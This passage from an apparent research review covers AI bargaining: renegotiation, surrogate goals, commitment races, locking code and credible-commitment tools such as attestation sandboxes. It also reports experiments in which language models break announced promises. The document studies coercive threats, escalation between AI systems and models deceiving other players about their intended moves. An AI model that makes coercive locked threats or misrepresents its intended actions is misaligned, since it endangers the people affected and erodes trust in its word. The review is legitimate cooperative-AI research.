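which is more than 40, so player 1 submits a program that asks everyone for 60. This satisfies participation independence, because the program asks for 60 whether or not player 2's program contains the rule. But if player 1 had known that it would not, asking for 60 would have brought only 30, and player 1 would have asked for 40. Player 1 therefore violates foreknowledge independence.

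With participation independence, including the rule does not weaken player 2's bargaining position. She faces a demand for 60 either way, and the rule protects her if she asks for 60 too. But player 1 still made a higher demand in the hope that she would include the rule. Foreknowledge independence would rule out that increase. It would also protect player 1, who could otherwise ask for 60 and get nothing if player 2 also asked for 60 but did not include the rule.

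In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players who add renegotiation to their programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because they choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same demands as its default. According to the agenda, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each player to prefer renegotiation. Both players can therefore ask for 60 in the model because each expects to get at least 40.

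Researchers have not settled whether players should also insist on foreknowledge independence. The agenda reports that some consider it important, but that the exact argument for it is less clear than the one for participation independence. It also describes its formal definitions of both conditions as provisional.

Foreknowledge independence would probably be harder to check. Player 2 can read player 1's program to see what it requires of programs with and without the rule, but she can't tell from it what player 1 would have written with different beliefs about her.

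The agenda suggests that surrogate goals might make some of this checking easier. An AI system adopts a surrogate goal when it designs its successor to care about something new, so that others will threaten that instead of what the original system values. Carrying out such a threat does less harm, but the successor still has a reason to avoid it and therefore not to make reckless demands. Others might then need to verify only that the successor has the new goal, not how it would have bargained without it.

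The order of these steps may matter. If the AI system fixes its demands before it adopts the surrogate goal, it knows that threats against the new goal will not harm anything it currently values, so it may demand more than the successor would have.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that other players can verify only after they have acted. In some cases, efficient algorithms can determine whether such an improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

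Neither form of independence restrains a player who refuses to renegotiate. Such a player might demand more from anyone whose program contains a renegotiation rule, perhaps assuming that people who include one are more willing to compromise. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out with their assumptions about beliefs. The agenda treats it as an open objection, because players may respond to crude signals like this if they fear that using more detailed information would make them easier to exploit.

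The published results also assume that players cannot influence each other's choice of program. A player who can publish a program first may be able to change what the other submits. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not depend on this assumption, but the point needs more careful checking.

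## Locking code and commitment races

Being the first to publish a program influences the other player only if they believe the program won't change. In the duopoly where firm 1 gets 0.05 and firm 2 gets 0.95, firm 1 can use a revision window to break the agreement and bargain for an equal split, which would lower firm 2's payoff by 0.45. Firm 2 can prevent this by locking its code, which means making it impossible or very costly to change, before firm 1 submits anything. Breaking the agreement would then leave firm 1 with nothing, so it does better to accept 0.05.

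But a lock protects whatever the program contains. Firm 1 could also lock a program that floods the market unless firm 2 accepts 0.05 and leaves 0.95 to firm 1. If firm 2 reads that program before locking its own, it has to accept. Each firm therefore wants to lock its code first, even if that leaves less time to think about the terms.

### The argument for a race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and so ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even if the other side made the threat only to extract a concession. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating.

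When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. Concern for reputation usually keeps people from behaving this way, but it matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes. Kokotajlo adds that the advantage can persist in repeated games.

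"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If player 1 locks a demand on Monday and player 2, unaware of it, locks one on Friday, player 1 gains nothing from having locked earlier. But if player 2 can predict on Sunday what player 1 will lock on Monday, player 2 may concede before the lock exists. An agent can therefore lose by learning about its rivals too soon, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little.

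In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

A small example, which is not his, shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose system 1 can use all 100 units of a resource, system 2 can use no more than 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its best possible result, which is about 67 for system 1 and 33 for system 2. If each system insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 units, even though each demand is fair by its own standard.

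One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the wish to influence others pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose better. They would all benefit from waiting and learning more, but each gains by committing slightly earlier than the rest.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people cannot commit themselves to lifelong revenge at will, whereas an AI system could adopt grim trigger by changing its code. AI systems may also be able to make threats credible more easily, find some rivals harder to retaliate against, and have less need to protect a reputation. People do sometimes fight ruinous wars, especially where there is no higher authority over them.

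A third objection is that any system persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that it could not do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He describes his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is big. He still suggests that solving bargaining might matter more than giving AI systems the right values.

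His point about grim trigger bears directly on renegotiation, because a lock takes away the players' option to forgive.

### When two demands cross

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying a lock takes time, so both may lock before either has seen what the other did.

The demand game, where each player asks for 40 or 60 out of 100 and both get nothing if both ask for 60, shows when this risk is worth taking. The calculation is original. Suppose your rival will lock a demand of 60 unless it sees yours in time, in which case it will ask for 40. Let c be the chance that the two locks cross. Locking then brings you 60(1 − c) on average, while waiting and giving way brings 40. Locking is better when

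60(1 − c) > 40, that is, when c < 1/3.

The chance of crossing, c, depends on how quickly the rival can verify your lock and how soon it would otherwise lock its own demand. If the rival would lock at a random moment, after ten days on average, c is below 1/3 if verification takes less than about four days. If the rival would lock after one day on average, verification has to take less than ten hours. As both sides speed up, crossing becomes more likely, until locking is worth no more than the 40 from giving way.

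Greedier demands make players willing to run a greater risk, because giving way to them leaves so little.

| Demand that each player would lock | What giving way leaves | Locking pays if the chance of crossing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 4% |
| 60 | 40 | 33% |
| 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 95 | 5 | 95% |

After a crossing, both players have 0 and would like to unlock. Suppose they manage to do so with probability u and then settle for 40 each. If the probability of a crossing is c, the expected payoff from locking is 60(1 − c) + 40uc, which is more than 40 when c is below 1/(3 − 2u). If unlocking works half the time, locking is better when the chance of a crossing is below 50%. If unlocking always works, locking is better unless a crossing is certain.

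Players who can unlock their code can recover after they have crashed, but they are also more willing to demand 60 in the first place. Similarly, the prospect of forgiveness makes cheating worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A lock that opens after a crash is also less useful for winning the race, because a rival who reads the code can exploit it just as they would exploit a program that yields. If the rival can read everything, it is hard to convince them that the lock is permanent while keeping a way to open it yourself.

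Locking a punishment clause also differs from locking a demand. Two players who lock their CliqueBots both benefit, because each can rely on an agreement that gives both of them 2. A player who locks a demand of 60 can only take 20 from the other player or cause a crash.

Making locks less reliable does not necessarily end the race. Suppose each player can try to lock a demand for the whole 100, and each attempt independently works with probability 1/2. If only one attempt works, that player gets everything. If both attempts work, both players get 0, and if neither works, they split the 100 equally. A player whose rival tries gets 37.5 on average by trying and 25 by not trying. If the rival doesn't try, those averages rise to 75 and 50. Both players therefore try, and both get 0 a quarter of the time.

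With more than two players, the voting rule affects whether bargaining is efficient. Miettinen and Vanberg, in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold, though each declaration binds only with some probability. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and efficient equilibria exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. If a majority or supermajority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

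### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol tries to stop crossings by making every commitment tentative for a fixed period. Players publish their commitments on a shared system that records their order of arrival, such as a blockchain or a registry run by an international body. Before a commitment becomes final, its owner decides whether to keep or withdraw it. That decision may depend on decisions about earlier commitments, but normally not on decisions about later ones.

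Suppose player 1 publishes a demand of 60, and player 2 publishes the same demand a moment later without having seen player 1's. Player 2 can choose to withdraw if player 1 does not. Player 1 cannot make its choice conditional in this way, so it keeps its demand and gets 60, while player 2 gets 40. The players encrypt these decisions when they submit them and reveal them only afterwards. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so a player cannot safely intimidate the other by revealing its decision in advance.

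Another rule lets the earlier player agree to wait for the later player's decision. This helps when the two find a better outcome than the one they hastily committed to. In Chicken, for instance, both drivers could stop, and the later one could pay a small sum for having lost.

The delay works like a revision window, but it also makes high demands low-risk. A player who publishes a demand of 60 gets 60 by being first and 40 by being second, so they never do worse than if they had asked for 40 at the start. Everyone therefore has a reason to publish a high demand immediately. The protocol trades one race at the beginning for stability afterwards, but if the first demand is for 95, the second player gets only 5.

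Player 2 can also refuse to withdraw, either to frighten player 1 into stopping or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Intermediaries create another loophole, because a player could announce a decision publicly and pay a reliable agent to encrypt and submit it. The other player would then believe the announcement, but nobody would learn enough to cancel the commitment.

The protocol's most serious weakness is that a player can lock code outside the shared system. The protocol works only if nearly everyone uses that system or penalises those who do not, and penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. A player with a faster or more credible private lock has little reason to join.

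### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI systems would not need to rush to make commitments. The systems it considers learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other, possibly without meeting. A system can refuse to run the simulation until it has finished thinking, so a rival gains nothing by committing earlier. Since each side knows that the other may be doing the same, both should commit to demands that are likely to be compatible.

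The essay also proposes a way to keep a small misjudgement from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side asks for 51% of a pie and is willing to leave the other 49%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other, but the process stops when both sides have 47%.

The second penalty is necessary because a greedy demand would otherwise carry no risk. Without the penalty, a player who asked for 70% would get it if the other player wanted only 30%, and would get the same 49% as after a modest demand if not.

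Applied to the demand game, the same rule gives each player a final share y that satisfies

y = 40 − 0.5 × (60 − y),

so y = 20. That is better than the 0 from an ordinary crash, but it raises the chance of crossing at which players will still lock a demand of 60 from 1/3 to 1/2.

The essay appeared on 12 April 2025. By the next day its author had become less confident and put the chance that the solution would work at 75%. The author doubted whether a system can think carefully about its own commitment without accidentally imagining its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it.

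On 16 April the author added a description of a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose a system refuses to give way to any fixed demand, except when a rival locked its demand before it could have known about this exception. The exception saves the system from crashes and cannot have encouraged those rivals, so every system has a reason to include it. A rival that locks a high demand without considering the other systems therefore still wins. The author now claims only that the penalty rule can keep a small overlap between demands from escalating.

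A commenter on the essay argued that refusing such a demand punishes the earlier decision to lock it in. If agents generally refuse, fewer will lock in such demands, and agents who hide how their demands came about will make all fixed demands look suspicious. The author thought this might better explain why such races could end fairly, but was less sure that they would. Refusal, like any policy of not rewarding threats, deters only players who expect it.

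### Updatelessness

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial beliefs, across all the situations it might face, and follows that policy whatever it later learns. Supporters argue that this removes the reason to race, because discovering that a rival has locked a demand of 60 does not force an updateless agent to ask for 40, and a rival who understands this gains nothing from the lock.

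Kokotajlo sees updatelessness as part of the problem, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that expects to benefit will want to become updateless early, but no real agent can work out every consequence of its policy beforehand. It has to decide how long to think before committing, and its rivals may be reading its thoughts while it does.

Critics add that the policy can be no better than the beliefs behind it. Suppose an agent believes that 90% of its rivals would notice a policy of never giving way and ask for 40, and that almost all of them would exploit a policy of giving way. It expects to get 54 on average by never giving way and little more than 40 by giving way, so it resolves never to give way. If it meets another agent with the same beliefs, both get 0, and neither changes course when it discovers the mistake.

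An agent could stay free to update on some facts but not on others. For example, it might study bargaining in general before it looks at what particular rivals are likely to do. That would make its commitments less foolish, but it would still have to decide when to look, and a rival may have locked in a demand by then.

### Leaving room to limit a crash

A program can permanently lock in a player's demand and still leave open what happens if the demands clash, as a renegotiation program does. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor, one demanding 50% and the other 80%. If talks fail, both try to seize power and one sets off a doomsday device. They could keep their demands and agree only not to use the device.

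A milder crash can tempt players to demand more, and it is still unsettled what conditions might prevent this. Players may also lose the option of making the crash milder before they think of using it. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal that would make threats against it less destructive. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

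A hasty demand could also rule out the option, since surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them first. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with near certainty. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent them. It has found informally that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given plenty of background material.

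Trying to protect the option could do harm. A general warning against early commitments might delay the ones that would make a safe Pareto improvement possible.

### Making a lock credible

A lock influences a rival only if the rival can verify it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) surveys ways AI systems might achieve this and finds serious drawbacks in all of them. Large neural networks may be as hard for one another to interpret as human brains are. A much more capable arbitrator could examine them, but it might cost more than the resulting agreements are worth. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but respond badly to events their builders did not foresee, as several false alarms in nuclear warning systems have shown.

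The essay suggests that threats may be harder to make credible than promises to cooperate. Verifying a commitment often takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper also cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple commitment devices are an exception, since they work better for destructive threats than for complicated trades.

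A system could instead hand its task to a successor that must follow instructions others can audit. But the successor may be no easier to understand than the original, and auditors must know that it is running the instructions they read. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes to code after inspection as one difficulty for program equilibrium.

Remote attestation addresses this by having a computer produce a signed report of the software it is running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a simpler check, which compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions just before the agent runs. It would catch a player who showed one program and ran another, but only if the swap changed at least one of those three components. It does not examine the underlying software or the host machine, or check other agents that the request reaches later.

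*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by controlling what an agent can do after the check. The parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, whose software both parties verify by attestation. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails.

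Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agency's AI agent that has a budget of 2,000 euros and may send a family's passport only to the consulate. The agent cannot break either limit, even if a malicious email persuades it to try. Machine-checked proofs in Lean show that such limits hold whatever the agent tries to do. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and isolation, the proof checker, and the descriptions of what each tool does.

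The guarantee covers one agent under one contract, and the designers have yet to evaluate how well such contracts work in practice. It addresses whether the agent can break the contract, but renegotiation depends on whether the two parties might agree to release the agent from it. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can also strengthen threats, and suggest requiring extra approval for some contracts.

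Smart contracts can lock terms without a single trusted operator, but they do not stop the race to commit first. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that whoever orders transactions on a blockchain can read other people's commitments and insert their own just before or after. They expect AI agents to compete to move first, perhaps by flooding the network to block rivals' commitments.

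Cryptographic proofs could show that a particular neural network produced a decision. When Sun and colleagues wrote, these proofs worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. A less demanding method is to watch for violations and penalise them afterwards, but this fails if the violator gains more from a single violation than the penalty takes away.

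A person can also make a commitment by choosing a product. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose an AI system partly because its built-in rules limit what it will do for them. Others can see which system a person uses and adjust their behaviour without signing anything. A user who can secretly switch systems has made no commitment, so the lock depends on others being able to identify the system in use at the time.

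### How firmly present systems can bind themselves

A language model's promise is a weak commitment. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in various one-shot games, then let each model choose its action privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, though they may be more likely to keep promises they choose themselves.

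In a later experiment, models made their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. The agents planned privately and announced their moves before acting. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announced move in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

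Agents sometimes broke their announcements without trying to cheat. In a game where diners split a bill equally, Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. But when the experimenters mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. A commitment that one model treats as binding may therefore not influence another.

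Agents sometimes promise things they can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies that depend on a tool or memory the agent lacks. Such a promise fails even if the agent doesn't want to break it.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied something close to a crossing. Two language models simultaneously requested resources from a shared pool, and both got nothing if their requests exceeded the pool. When their goals conflicted most, they requested too much in 24.7% of rounds, even though they could exchange up to five messages each beforehand. Models playing copies of themselves did so in about 78% of rounds without messages and 30% with them. The models were not locking demands, and the payoffs differed from those of the demand game, so these rates cannot show whether locking would have benefited the models.

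Enforcement by code gave better results in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of models crossed a board by paying for each square with the matching colour, and they could promise to cover each other's later moves. Without a contract, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Some failures were deliberate, and others happened because the model had run out of the right colour.

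When a program enforced the agreed payments, the models' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The weaker player gained most on boards where only one player needed help. On boards where both needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a contract enforced by code and 61% without a contract. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, both reached it in only 46%, partly because the players relied on an incomplete agreement and made fewer further deals.

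The models negotiated these contracts before the game and could not reopen them during play. Wyse and colleagues list opportunities for renegotiation as future work.
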